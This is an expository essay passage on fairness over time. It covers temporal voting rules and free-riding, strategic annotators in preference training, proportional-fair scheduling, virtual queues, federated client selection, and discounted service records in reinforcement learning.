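Any rule that gives more influence to people who lost earlier votes also gives people a reason to pretend they lost. Suppose four people vote on two updates under Perpetual PAV. In the first, everyone wants faster replies. In the second, Ines and Omar want shorter answers, the other two want longer ones, and a tie goes to longer answers. If all four vote honestly, each has a weight of 1/2 after the first update. Each side then has a total weight of 1 in the second vote, so longer answers win the tie.

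Now suppose Ines pretends to want a dark theme in the first vote. Faster replies, which Ines actually wants, still win by 3 to 1. But Ines has no recorded win, so Ines's weight stays at 1, and shorter answers win the second vote by 1.5 to 1.0. Ines has gained an update by hiding support for one that would have won anyway.

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) uses a similar case to prove that this is possible under every rule in two large families, except the one that only adds up approvals. One family includes Perpetual PAV, and the other includes rules that put the worst-off voter first. Ignoring unanimous rounds doesn't solve the problem. Ines could do the same under Perpetual Consensus or Perpetual Quota, and would end up with three times the weight of each honest voter instead of twice.

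Free-riding can leave the free-rider worse off when issues are decided one at a time, because extra weight can change the winner of one round, which changes everyone's weights in the next. Working out whether free-riding will help is computationally hard and requires knowing how everyone will vote on every issue. In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that it helped more often than it hurt, but that the risk of harm was significant. If too many people free-ride at once, the popular option can lose.

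Borodin and Lueger (2026) show in *Online Temporal Voting* that the temptation to lie comes entirely from later rounds. Under Perpetual Phragmén, and under any rule that gives voters weights and picks the option with the highest total, nobody can improve the result of the current round by lying about what they approve, so someone who cares only about this month's update has no reason to lie. Ines lied because of the second vote. When releases come every few weeks, organized groups will probably think ahead too.

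Borodin and Lueger also examine how much one liar can harm others. Under a rule that guarantees one win to every large enough group that agrees, a single liar can't leave their own group with none, since lying benefits the liar only if they win something. PJR promises larger groups more wins, but one member's lie can make such a group appear not to agree, and the group can then lose many of those wins.

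### Annotators who exaggerate

Similar problems arise in a single round of preference training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to steer the finished model. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can gain by misreporting. The paper proves that existing methods for combining diverse preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. In one method that aims for the highest average reward, a single annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about.

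With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. With ten annotators, a rule that follows one voter might satisfy that voter and give the other nine no reward.

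So memory doesn't cause misreporting, but it does make the effect of a lie last longer. Under a memoryless rule, an annotator who exaggerates has to exaggerate again in the next round. Under a rule with a permanent record, one false complaint keeps adding to that annotator's weight.

### What a developer could do about it

The surest defense against dishonest voting is to ignore the past and count approvals equally. Voters then do best by voting honestly, but A again gets all ten updates. Another defense is a rule studied by Borodin and Lueger, under which voters take turns choosing in a fixed rotation. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only on the voter's own turn and nothing carries over to later turns. If ten representatives took turns in the running example, the groups would again get five, three and two updates. After $q$ complete rotations, any group whose members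 agree has at least $q/(q+1)$ of what PJR guarantees, or about 91% after ten rotations.

But with ten representatives and monthly updates, ten rotations take more than eight years. Lackner and Maly reject this kind of rule outright because it considers only one person's wishes in each round. For example, a representative whose turn it is can choose a new font even if the other nine want a crash fixed.

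Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a defense against annotators who lie in preference training. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Under some restrictive assumptions, annotators gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

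Using the median disadvantages minorities with strong preferences. Suppose three annotators value brevity at 1 and two value it at −5. The median is 1, and it stays at 1 if one of the three exaggerates and reports 100. It also stays at 1 if the other two truly value brevity at −50. The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how extreme reports are, but some people who give extreme reports are telling the truth about how badly the model serves them.

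Secrecy may reduce free-riding, since people need to know what will win before they can safely oppose it. A developer could announce each choice separately and keep the ballots hidden until it has decided. But this would make it harder for users to check that the developer applied the rule correctly.

I think developers should, where possible, measure how well the model serves a group instead of asking its members. It's much harder to fake a high error rate on held-out Swahili documents than to lie on a survey. Measurement works less well for preferences about things like tone or length, where people's reports are most of the evidence.

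### From votes to models

In May 2026, Bachmann and colleagues proposed applying this research to the control of AI. They treat a deployed system as a voting rule that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and produces one output. An auditor can then check whether the system keeps disregarding the same people over a series of requests. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students choose a degree. If the chatbot repeatedly leaves out a university that offers suitable courses, the university has a complaint that no single answer would reveal.

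They suggest turning requirements from voting theory into measurements by counting how often a system violates them, which seems more realistic than expecting a language model to satisfy a theorem. However, they don't choose a rule for sharing influence over time, and they leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have. They also note that a good rule would account for how strongly an outcome affects each person. Most of this research uses approval ballots, which can't show that. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to voters who rank their options, but a ranking doesn't distinguish a mild preference from an urgent need.

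The comparison with voting is weakest where an update can be a compromise, because much of the case for memory in voting depends on having a single winner that can't be divided. The running example assumes that the developer can fix only one complaint a month. If the developer could instead divide the month's work 50–30–20, every group would get its share every month and nobody would need a record of past losses. Group weights in training are already shares of this kind. Bachmann and colleagues also treat choosing training data as dividing a whole into portions instead of picking a winner.

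Some choices about a model can't be divided either. In Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation, one group wanted concise answers and another wanted detailed ones, and an answer of middling length would have suited neither. Alternating between the two would serve each group properly part of the time, but the default would keep changing.

Voting theory also assumes that a win is worth something when it happens, which is true of releases but not of training steps. Even when each win is a release, its benefit can last, unlike that of a win in a vote about dinner. Suppose every fix in the running example keeps working until the end of the tenth month. If A, B and C win months 8, 9 and 10 in that order, A's five fixes provide 31 months of benefit, B's three provide 16 and C's two provide 8. C then has 20% of the users and 20% of the fixes, but only 15% of the benefit, because it waited until April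 for its first fix.

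## Proportional-fair scheduling and guaranteed minimum shares

Most voting rules count every win equally, although an update can be worth much more to a group in one month than in the next. Mobile networks have similar variation. In a simple system, a base station chooses one phone to send data to in each 1.67-millisecond slot. A phone's current rate, the amount of data it could receive in the next slot, depends on its location and on changing radio conditions. If the station always chose the phone with the highest current rate, it would send the most data overall, but phones with weak signals would get almost nothing.

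Qualcomm's solution, proportional-fair scheduling, compares each phone's current rate with that phone's own past. Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, set it out as follows. Let $r_i$ be phone $i$'s current rate and $R_i$ its average rate so far, with a slot that went to another phone counting as zero. The station gives the slot to the phone with the highest ratio $r_i/R_i$ and then updates every average:

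$$R_i \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)R_i + \varepsilon\, x_i r_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for the phone that got the slot and 0 for the others. Each update shrinks the influence of all earlier slots by the same factor, $1-\varepsilon$, which engineers call exponential smoothing.

Suppose phone A is near the mast and phone B is far away. Their averages start at 5 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which is much higher than in a real network.

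| Slot | A's rate | B's rate | A's average | B's average | A's ratio | B's ratio | Who gets the slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** | 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 5.50 | 0.90 | 1.45 | **2.22** | B |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 4.95 | 1.01 | **2.42** | 1.98 | A |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 5.66 | 0.91 | **1.41** | 1.10 | A |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 5.89 | 0.82 | **1.36** | 1.22 | A |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 6.10 | 0.74 | 1.31 | **1.36** | B |

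Always choosing the highest current rate would have given A all six slots, and always choosing the lowest average would have given them all to B. Under proportional fairness, B gets its first slot when its signal is good. A's and B's current rates don't change from slot 4 to slot 6, but by slot 6 B's average has fallen far enough for B to get the slot despite a poor signal. A rule that used only current rates, with no random tie-breaking, would have made the same choice in all three slots.

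### Priority without a debt

The ratio looks like a rule of thumb, but Kushner and Whiting show that it follows from an objective, the sum of the logarithms of the phones' average rates:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log R_i.$$

The derivative of $\log R_i$ is $1/R_i$, and one slot changes $R_i$ by $\varepsilon(x_i r_i - R_i)$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the slot therefore changes $U$ by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{x_i r_i - R_i}{R_i} = \varepsilon\left(\frac{r_j}{R_j} - N\right),$$

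where $j$ is the phone that gets the slot and $N$ is the number of phones. The station's choice affects only $r_j/R_j$, so the phone with the highest ratio raises $U$ the most, or lowers it the least.

Kushner and Whiting add a small constant to each average so that the station never divides by zero. If we replace averages with totals, count each win as 1 and set the constant to 1, a user's weight becomes $1/(1+s)$ after $s$ wins. Perpetual PAV, the voting rule that gave five fixes to group A, three to B and two to C, uses the same weight.

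A developer could apply the same objective to releases. Let $R_g$ be group $g$'s average benefit from the releases so far. If the groups are equally large, the developer would raise the sum of logarithms by weighting each group in proportion to $1/R_g$. The two groups that were equal today but had records of 0.80 and 0.56 would get 41% and 59% of the weight, a much milder correction than the 8% and 92% that *APPA*'s formula gave them.

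Phone B gets priority because the derivation assumes that each phone's average over time is what matters, and that a gain matters more when that average is low. It doesn't assume that the station owes B anything. B's average may be low simply because its owner is in a basement. So a developer can give priority to groups with poor records without accepting any of the five premises about unmet claims and compensation.

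Both assumptions are necessary. If the developer added up the plain averages instead of their logarithms, a group's past wouldn't affect the value of helping it now. The past also wouldn't matter if the developer took the logarithm of each group's benefit from each release separately and added those up, because the terms for earlier releases are already fixed. The choice between the logarithm of an average and an average of logarithms is a technical version of the dispute over whether equality applies to whole lives or to each moment. Proportional fairness applies it to whole lives, or at least to a group's whole history with one product.

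### How strong the priority should be

The logarithm is one member of a larger family. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, presented a generalized definition of fairness for internet traffic, and engineers now usually write the family as

$$g_\alpha(R) = \frac{R^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad g_1(R) = \log R.$$

The derivative is $R^{-\alpha}$ in every case, so the station gives the slot to the phone with the highest $r_i R_i^{-\alpha}$. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (Destounis, Paschos and Gesbert, 2018) describes how the outcome depends on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0, past averages have no effect and the phone with the highest current rate gets the slot. When $\alpha$ is 1, the rule is proportional fairness. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the outcome approaches max-min fairness, which puts the phone with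 the lowest long-run average first. In slot 5 of the example, B would score 1.49 and A 0.23 with $\alpha=2$, so B would get a slot that it loses under proportional fairness.

A developer can use $\alpha$ to compare rules that look unrelated. With records of 0.80 and 0.56, $\alpha$ would have to be nearly 7 to match the split that *APPA*'s formula gives. Mobile operators seem to prefer a much gentler rule, since Destounis and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that base stations use an $\alpha$ of about 1.

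Even proportional fairness can substantially reduce the total amount of data delivered. Destounis and colleagues simulated ten phones with good signals and added others whose average rate was a hundred times lower. Compared with maximizing the total, proportional fairness delivered almost 10% less data with one weak phone and 40% less with ten. The ten weak phones took up about half the slots and received hardly any data in them.

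The proposed remedy is to block some phones temporarily and be fair to the rest, using a counter to ensure that each subscriber gets service often enough across many sessions. A developer could similarly leave a group that needs a lot of resources out of one release and return to it in the next. But a phone in a basement needs far fewer resources once it moves out, whereas a language with little text may keep needing a lot of them for years, so the developer might keep finding reasons to postpone it.

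### What the averages settle down to

Kushner and Whiting proved that this rule does well in the long run even though it looks only one slot ahead. Their proof assumes that every phone always has data waiting and that radio conditions vary in a reasonably regular way. They showed that when $\varepsilon$ is small, the averages end up very close to one particular set of values, whatever their starting values, and that no other way of assigning slots settles at a higher sum of logarithms. Stolyar extended the theory to a broad class of systems and to other objectives with diminishing returns in *On the asymptotic optimality of the gradient scheduling algorithm for multiuser throughput* (2005).

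The result also means that a low starting average affects a phone only temporarily. The phone gets extra slots for a while, and then the station treats it exactly as it would have otherwise.

In one of Kushner and Whiting's examples, two phones could receive an average of 572 and 128 bits per slot. If they took turns, they would get 286 and 64. Proportional fairness gives them 429 and 96, a gain of 50% for each, because the station sends data to each phone when its signal is strong relative to its usual level. Each phone still gets half the slots, and the first still receives about four and a half times as much data as the second. Proportional fairness stops the station from neglecting the weaker phone but doesn't equalize the two phones' data rates. If a model learned Swahili more slowly than English from the same amount of training, a developer following this rule shouldn't expect it to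 reach the same level in both.

A station needs each phone's current rate, and measuring it takes time. In *Joint Channel Probing and Proportional Fair Scheduling in Wireless Networks* (Zhou, Fan and Guo, 2010), the station can use part of each slot to test phones one by one. The best policy starts with the phone that has the highest expected ratio and stops when the time taken by another test would probably outweigh the gain. For a developer with hundreds of groups, this suggests first testing the groups whose records and likely gains make them the strongest candidates, instead of testing every group before every update.

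The guarantees don't ensure that queues stay short when data arrives over time. *Instability of the Proportional Fair Scheduling Algorithm for HDR* (Andrews, 2004) gives a simple example in which six versions of proportional fairness are all unstable, meaning that they let some phone's queue of waiting data grow without limit although another schedule could have kept every queue short. Kushner and Whiting extended their convergence results to data that arrives at random, but in their model a full queue discards whatever arrives next, so the averages can settle down while data is lost. The rule tracks only what each phone has received, so a developer who relied on it could likewise fail to notice that a group with a good average had a growing list of unsolved problems.

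The station also has to choose how far back to average. At 1,000 slots a second, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 corresponds to roughly ten seconds. A smaller $\varepsilon$ measures each phone's average more accurately but responds more slowly when a phone moves. It also makes a waiting phone gain priority more slowly. If the phone's current rate stays the same, its ratio doubles after about seven missed slots when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but only after about 6,900 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. Kushner and Whiting advise against a plain average over the whole past, because a few unusual early values can distort it for a long time.

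### Guaranteeing a minimum share

Proportional fairness promises nobody a particular amount. An engineer who wants to promise each user at least a share $\beta$ of the rounds can keep a *virtual queue* for each one. No data waits in this queue. It is a counter, $Z$, that starts at zero and changes after every round:

$$Z(t+1) = \max\big(Z(t) + \beta - x(t),\, 0\big),$$

where $x(t)$ is 1 if the user got the round and 0 if not. The engineer then gives more priority to users with longer queues.

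It takes only a few steps to show why this works. Taking the maximum with zero can raise the counter but never lower it, so $Z(t+1)$ is at least $Z(t)+\beta-x(t)$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds, the final value $Z_T$ is at least $T\beta$ minus the number of rounds the user got. Dividing by $T$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x(t) \;\geq\; \beta - \frac{Z_T}{T}.$$

If the queue stays below some fixed limit, $Z_T/T$ shrinks towards zero, and the user's long-run share is at least $\beta$.

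Suppose group C has a guaranteed share of 0.2 and misses ten rounds in a row. Its queue grows by 0.2 each round and reaches 2.0. Each round C then receives lowers the queue by 0.8, so three in a row bring it to 1.2, then 0.4, then zero. C has now received three of 13 rounds, or 23%.

But the guarantee doesn't require C to catch up. If C instead gets every fifth round after the first ten, its queue keeps returning to 2.0 but never exceeds it. C's overall share is 18% after 100 rounds and 19.8% after 1,000, so it approaches the promised 20% even though C never gets back the two rounds it missed at the start. A stable virtual queue therefore prevents a group from being neglected indefinitely, but it can leave an early shortfall uncorrected.

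How soon a group catches up depends on a second number, $V$, which sets the importance of efficiency. In the running example, suppose the developer scores each fix as $V$ times the number of users it helps, in tenths of all users, plus the group's queue. For simplicity, suppose also that only C has a guarantee. A's fix then scores $5V$ and C's scores $2V + Z$, so the developer picks C's fix once C's queue, $Z$, exceeds $3V$. That first happens in month 9 with $V=0.5$ and in month 17 with $V=1$. In both cases C then gets every fifth fix. A higher $V$ makes the developer more efficient early on by making C wait longer.

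Proportional-fair scheduling can also use virtual queues. In *MIMO Downlink Scheduling with Non-Perfect Channel State Knowledge* (2009), each user has a queue of length $Z$, and $V$ is a constant. In each slot, the queue grows by $V/Z$, up to a maximum, instead of by a fixed share, and shrinks by the data the user receives. When growth and shrinkage balance, the user's average rate $R$ equals $V/Z$, so $Z = V/R$. Serving the user with the highest product of queue length and current rate $r$ then means serving the user with the highest $r/R$.

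An engineer can also combine proportional fairness with guaranteed minimum shares. *Optimal Utility Based Multi-User Throughput Allocation subject to Throughput Constraints* adds counters to a proportional-fair type of scheduler to keep each user's rate between a minimum and a maximum. Guarantees like this can reduce total traffic by more than the amount they guarantee. Girici, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Fair Scheduling in OFDMA-based Wireless Systems with QoS Constraints*, simulated a network that guarantees rates for calls and video and shares the rest proportionally among people downloading files. Ten extra voice calls carried only 0.32 megabits a second but reduced total traffic by about 1.2 to 1.4 megabits a second, because the network can't delay a call until the signal improves.

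Guarantees also have to be achievable. If the developer can make one fix a month and promises each of three groups 40% of the fixes, at least one group's queue will grow forever. C's queue will also grow forever if the developer promises C a lower loss than a model of that size can reach and adds the excess to the queue after each release.

### Whose devices train the model

Virtual queues are already used in federated learning, a form of machine learning that trains a model across many devices, or clients. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, each trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results. The server can't use every client in every round, and it has to wait for the slowest one it chose. Always choosing fast clients saves time but leaves out slow clients' data.

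In *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave each client a virtual queue. In their simulation, the server chose up to eight of 40 clients per round and guaranteed each client 15% of the rounds, where random selection could be expected to give it 20%. The server used past rounds to predict each client's speed, and looked for a set of clients with long queues and a short expected wait. There were four classes of client, and the slowest took four times as long to train as the fastest.

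On two image-recognition tasks, fairer selection generally produced more accurate final models. Random selection gave the highest final accuracy but took the most time. Giving efficiency more weight by raising $V$ shortened every round, but it could slow training overall. On the harder task, the model did better at any given time during training with $V=20$ than with $V=50$, because $V=50$ needed more rounds.

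A later method makes the size of a client's claim depend on how useful the client has been. In Shi, Liu and colleagues' *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023), when the server passes over a client, the client's queue grows faster if its earlier contributions usually improved the model. The server chose four of 40 clients per round. In six tests, final accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points higher than with the 2020 method. However, a version with ordinary queues did about equally well on the harder of the two tasks, so the adjustment for usefulness can't explain the whole gain. For groups of users, such an adjustment could do harm. If a developer had collected careless annotations for one group, that group's data would rarely improve the model, so its claim to more attention would grow more slowly.

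The more recent *FairEnergy* (Marnissi, EL Hammouti and Bergou, 2025) replaces the guarantee's long-run average with a short memory. Each round, it keeps 60% of a device's participation record and adds 0.4 if the server chose that device. When the record falls below 0.2, a multiplier starts to grow and makes the server more likely to choose the device, much as a virtual queue would. The short memory makes the minimum share more like a limit on waiting. For example, a device that took part in every third round would have a record of 0.18 just before its turn, which is below the threshold.

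Under *FairEnergy*, each of 50 devices took part in between 401 and 413 training rounds. Choosing the devices with the most informative updates instead produced a range of 50 to 697. *FairEnergy* reached 80% accuracy with 71% less energy than that method and 79% less than random selection. These savings are weak evidence about fairness, because *FairEnergy* also compressed the devices' updates and divided up the radio bandwidth more efficiently. The accuracy results are more relevant: choosing the most informative updates was about as accurate as *FairEnergy*, so equalizing participation had little effect on accuracy in this experiment.

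Equal participation may be the wrong target if many clients hold similar data. In *Emulating Full Participation*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) require roughly equal participation only among clients with similar data. They found that this requirement alone can lead the server to choose from one cluster of similar clients and ignore another, so they also require each round's selection to resemble the full population.

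All these rounds are training steps, and taking part in one uses a phone's battery without improving its owner's service. A minimum share of participation can be justified if it improves the finished model, as it seemed to in the 2020 experiments, or if the server pays clients for taking part. These studies report accuracy on a common test set, so they can't show whether the clients that took part more often got a model that served them better.

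### Groups that were absent

A group can have a poor record because it wasn't using the model. Perhaps the model had no users in the group's language yet, or the group's members didn't need it. Network designers disagree about what a user who has been away should get on returning, and two older methods for sharing a link show the disagreement most clearly.

Suppose A and B each reserve half of a link that carries one packet per tick. For 100 ticks B sends nothing and A uses the whole link. Then B returns, and both have plenty to send. VirtualClock, a method from 1990, gives each user a clock that moves forward two ticks per packet, since someone entitled to half the link should send a packet every two ticks. The user whose clock is furthest behind sends next. After 100 packets, A's clock shows 200. B's clock starts from the real time, 100, so B gets the next 50 ticks while A waits, one tick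 for each packet A sent beyond its half.

Fair queueing measures progress with a shared clock that runs faster when fewer users are competing. Using capacity that nobody else wanted therefore doesn't put A ahead of B on this measure, and the two users alternate as soon as B returns. A rule that equalized total packets would instead give B the next 100 ticks.

Fair queueing is the more justified approach when capacity would otherwise go unused, because A's extra packets take nothing from B. Training is a harder case, because the training that went to other groups persists in the model's parameters and may leave newcomers with a model that fits them badly. But the developer can address that present shortfall without penalizing the other groups for the training they received in the past.

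Credit schemes offer a compromise. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes Karma, a 2023 method for sharing computing resources in which users earn credits when others borrow what they have donated, and spend credits when they borrow themselves. Absent users earn credit only if somebody else uses their share. At one setting, Karma is the same as always raising the lowest total so far. *Credit Fairness* notes that the other settings have no formal theory yet.

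*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a system in which pairs of strangers compete for things like a ride or the right to cross an intersection first. People gain points by yielding and lose them by going first. Someone who can wait today can save up priority for an urgent day, which simple counts of past wins don't allow. The points are not for sale, so rich users can't buy priority.

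Taking past allocations into account gives people a reason to misstate what they need. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) studies a version of max-min fairness that does this. With a single resource, lying can sometimes multiply what a user gets by about 1.4, but never by more than 1.5.

The scheduling rules treat an absence in quite different ways:

| Rule | During the absence | On return |
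|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness, average keeps falling | The group's average approaches zero | The group wins almost every round at first |
| Proportional fairness, average frozen | Nothing changes | The group continues where it left off |
| Virtual queue | The queue grows by the guaranteed share each round | The group has priority until the queue shrinks |
| VirtualClock | The clocks of groups that exceed their share run ahead | The group goes before those groups for a time |
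| Fair queueing | No claim builds up | The group gets an equal share at once |
| Karma | The group earns credits if others borrow its share | The group can spend its credits |

Kushner and Whiting use the frozen average for phones with no data waiting. For a new phone, they recommend starting with an estimate of the average it will eventually reach, because a phone whose average starts at zero takes slots even when its signal is very poor. Huang and colleagues' virtual queues, by contrast, keep growing while a client is offline, so a client that is often away returns with higher priority than one that is always available and gets its share.

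A frozen average or fair queueing seems right for a group that had no use for earlier releases, such as speakers of a language the developer has just added. In a phone network, an empty queue means there is nothing to download, but people who have stopped asking a chatbot questions in Swahili may have given up on it because the answers were bad. If the developer freezes their record whenever their traffic falls, the worst releases will affect that record least. The developer would have to ask some of the people who left why they did before deciding how to treat their absence.

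## How much of the past to remember in reinforcement learning and bandits

In reinforcement learning, a program works out its own rule by trial and error, whereas an engineer who runs a mobile network writes the scheduling rule in advance. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. To learn a policy that is fair over time, it needs some information about what has happened so far and a reward that reflects fairness. The designer has to choose both, and keeping a complete record of the past can make learning much harder.

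### When to judge a sequence

Alamdari and colleagues, whose vaccine example compared two ways of sending 40,000 doses to each of two countries, define four kinds of fairness over time. They differ in when somebody checks how well each country has done so far:

- *Long-term fairness* considers only the end of the process.
- *Periodic fairness* considers fixed intervals, such as every quarter.
- *Anytime fairness* considers every step.
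- *Bounded fairness* considers the moments when some condition holds, such as each time another million doses have arrived.

The table shows country A's lead over country B, in doses received so far.

| End of month | A's shipments first, then B's | Equal shipments every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two plans are equally fair by the long-term standard. Checking every two months shows the 40,000-dose gap at its widest, while checking monthly shows an average gap of 20,000. Bounded fairness is the most useful of the four for AI developers because releases come at irregular intervals. Developers can check each group's results at every release and ignore the training steps in between.

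The results of the checks also have to be combined into one judgment. Suppose the countries share another 80,000 doses and B goes first this time. If we add up the leads and count B's as negative, the total is zero, so the second distribution makes up for the first. If we add up only the sizes of the gaps, the second distribution doubles the unfairness. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the first method requires keeping track of who was ahead at each check, which a single fairness score per month doesn't show. Philosophers disagree over the same choice when some compare people's whole lives and others compare people at each moment.

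Cumulative totals also don't show how regularly people get their turns, which is why some voting rules limit losing streaks. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how evenly each participant's wins are spaced, and *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites work on voting, fair division and optimization to argue that totals are not enough.

### Giving the learner a memory

Standard reinforcement learning assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Fairness over time usually breaks this assumption. Suppose a shop bakes one donut at a time and the state is the list of customers at the counter. Which customer it is fairest to serve next depends on how many donuts each has already had, and the state doesn't include that.

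Alamdari and colleagues restore the property by adding a memory, $m_t$, to the state, $s_t$. After each action, $a_t$, a fixed rule updates the memory:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

If three customers have had 3, 1 and 2 donuts, and the second gets the next one, the memory changes from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 2, 2). The policy then chooses an action based on the state and the memory, and needs no other information about the past. For periodic fairness, the memory also has to count the steps since the last check.

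They prove that a finite memory is enough only if the measure of how well people have done can take finitely many values. A finite memory is therefore not enough for a total that can grow forever, although they note that this may not matter if the policy runs for only a short time.

A bigger memory also gives the learner more situations to learn about. The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, reduces this problem by generating hypothetical experiences from real ones. Customers come and go regardless of how many donuts they have had, so after serving someone when the counts were (3, 1, 2), the learner can calculate what would have followed if the counts had been (4, 2, 2), and learn from both cases.

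In a simulated shop with five customers and 100 donuts, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than learners that used the same counts without invented experiences, learners that tracked only each customer's lead over the worst-off, and learners that relied on a neural network's own memory. It also did best in a simulation of a bank lending to two groups, where every method met the bank's profit target. Some of its advantage in the shop may come from batch size, since FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 experiences while the learner with the same counts used batches of 64.

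### Letting the record fade

Kumar and Yeoh propose a memory that stays small however long the process lasts. If $u_{g,t}$ is the benefit that group $g$ gets in round $t$, its service record is

$$Z_{g,t} = \gamma_p Z_{g,t-1} + u_{g,t},$$

where $\gamma_p$, the past discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At 0, the record contains only the current round, so the rule is memoryless. At 1, it is the plain total of everything the group has received, which Kumar and Yeoh call perfect recall. In between, a benefit from $k$ rounds ago counts $\gamma_p^k$ times as much as one today. If no round brings more than $u_{\max}$, the record can never exceed

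$$u_{\max}\left(1 + \gamma_p + \gamma_p^2 + \cdots\right) = \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p}.$$

With $\gamma_p = 0.9$ and benefits of at most 1, the limit on the discounted record is 10. Under perfect recall, the record could reach 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. Apart from its scale, the discounted record is the same as the smoothed average in proportional-fair scheduling, with $\gamma_p = 1-\varepsilon$.

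Two figures help in choosing the factor. The *half-life*, $\ln(1/2)/\ln(\gamma_p)$, is the number of rounds after which a benefit counts half as much. The *effective window*, $1/(1-\gamma_p)$, is the number of rounds that would have the same total weight if each counted fully. The name is slightly misleading, since at $\gamma_p = 0.9$ the effective window is ten rounds, but the last ten rounds carry only 65% of the weight.

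Both figures are in rounds, so the same factor can cover very different lengths of time. At 0.9, the half-life is 6.6 rounds. That is more than half a year for a developer who releases a model every month, but 33 hours for one who releases a model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does.

### The newcomer

Kumar and Yeoh's example of Alice, who is alone for ten rounds before Bob joins, shows the factor's effect. Suppose each round brings one item, worth 1 to either of them, and it goes to whoever has the lower record. Bob's record is zero when he arrives, and the last two columns show how many rounds in a row he then wins.

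| Past discount factor | Half-life | Effective window | Alice alone for 10 rounds | Alice alone for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 10 | 49 |
| 1 (perfect recall) | None | Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

Under perfect recall, Bob wins for as many rounds as Alice spent alone. With discounting, he wins for no longer than the discount's half-life, rounded up to a whole round. Alice's record is at most $1/(1-\gamma_p)$ when Bob arrives. After $k$ rounds, it has shrunk to $\gamma_p^k$ times that starting size, and Bob's has grown to $(1-\gamma_p^k)/(1-\gamma_p)$. The two records are equal when $\gamma_p^k$ is one half, or sooner if Alice's started below its maximum.

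But discounting is a crude solution because it treats absence and neglect alike. If Bob had been there for all ten rounds and received nothing, his record would also be zero, and a discount factor of 0.9 would cut his run of wins from ten rounds to five. The example is a better argument for choosing starting values carefully than for forgetting, because a good starting value avoids overcompensating newcomers without undercompensating neglected groups. If Bob's record starts level with Alice's, they take turns from the beginning, even without discounting.

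Discounting can also make an unfair history look fair without compensating anyone. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) describes two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over four semesters, with three courses to assign in each later semester. A rule with no memory splits the new courses evenly, so the gap of five courses never closes. A rule with full memory gives the first lecturer no courses in the next semester and half a course in the one after, which makes the totals equal.

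Torres and colleagues then discount the past while splitting new courses evenly. Their fairness score reaches 0.99 out of 1 after two semesters with a discount factor of 0.25, after five semesters with 0.5, and after 26 with 0.9. The first lecturer has still taught five more courses than the second, though the paper describes the faster rise in the score as compensating for the past more quickly. A developer who uses a discounted record to set group weights should therefore judge the results by undiscounted totals.

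### Where perfect recall broke down

Kumar and Yeoh did judge results that way in their main experiment, which tested whether a learner can handle a record that keeps growing. In each step, the learner gave two items to two of ten people. Eight people valued an item at a random amount between 0 and 1 that changed every step, while the other two always valued it between 0.8 and 1. The learner saw everyone's current values and records. Its reward was 90% the change in welfare, calculated from the records, and 10% the total benefit in that step.

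The researchers trained each version for a million steps with PPO, a standard algorithm. They tried both egalitarian and Nash welfare, repeated every setting ten times, and varied the episode length from 100 to 10,000 steps. The records reset to zero after each episode.

| Memory | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Very unequal at every length |
| Perfect recall | Fair up to about 500 steps, and no better than no memory at 10,000 |
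| Discounted | Could learn fair policies at every length, with a suitable factor |

The best factor depended on the goal. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but egalitarian welfare needed 0.99 because its reward reflects only changes to the worst-off person's record, which gives the learner less information to learn from. With a factor of 0.999, results were close to those with perfect recall up to about 1,000 steps, the factor's effective window, and better beyond that.

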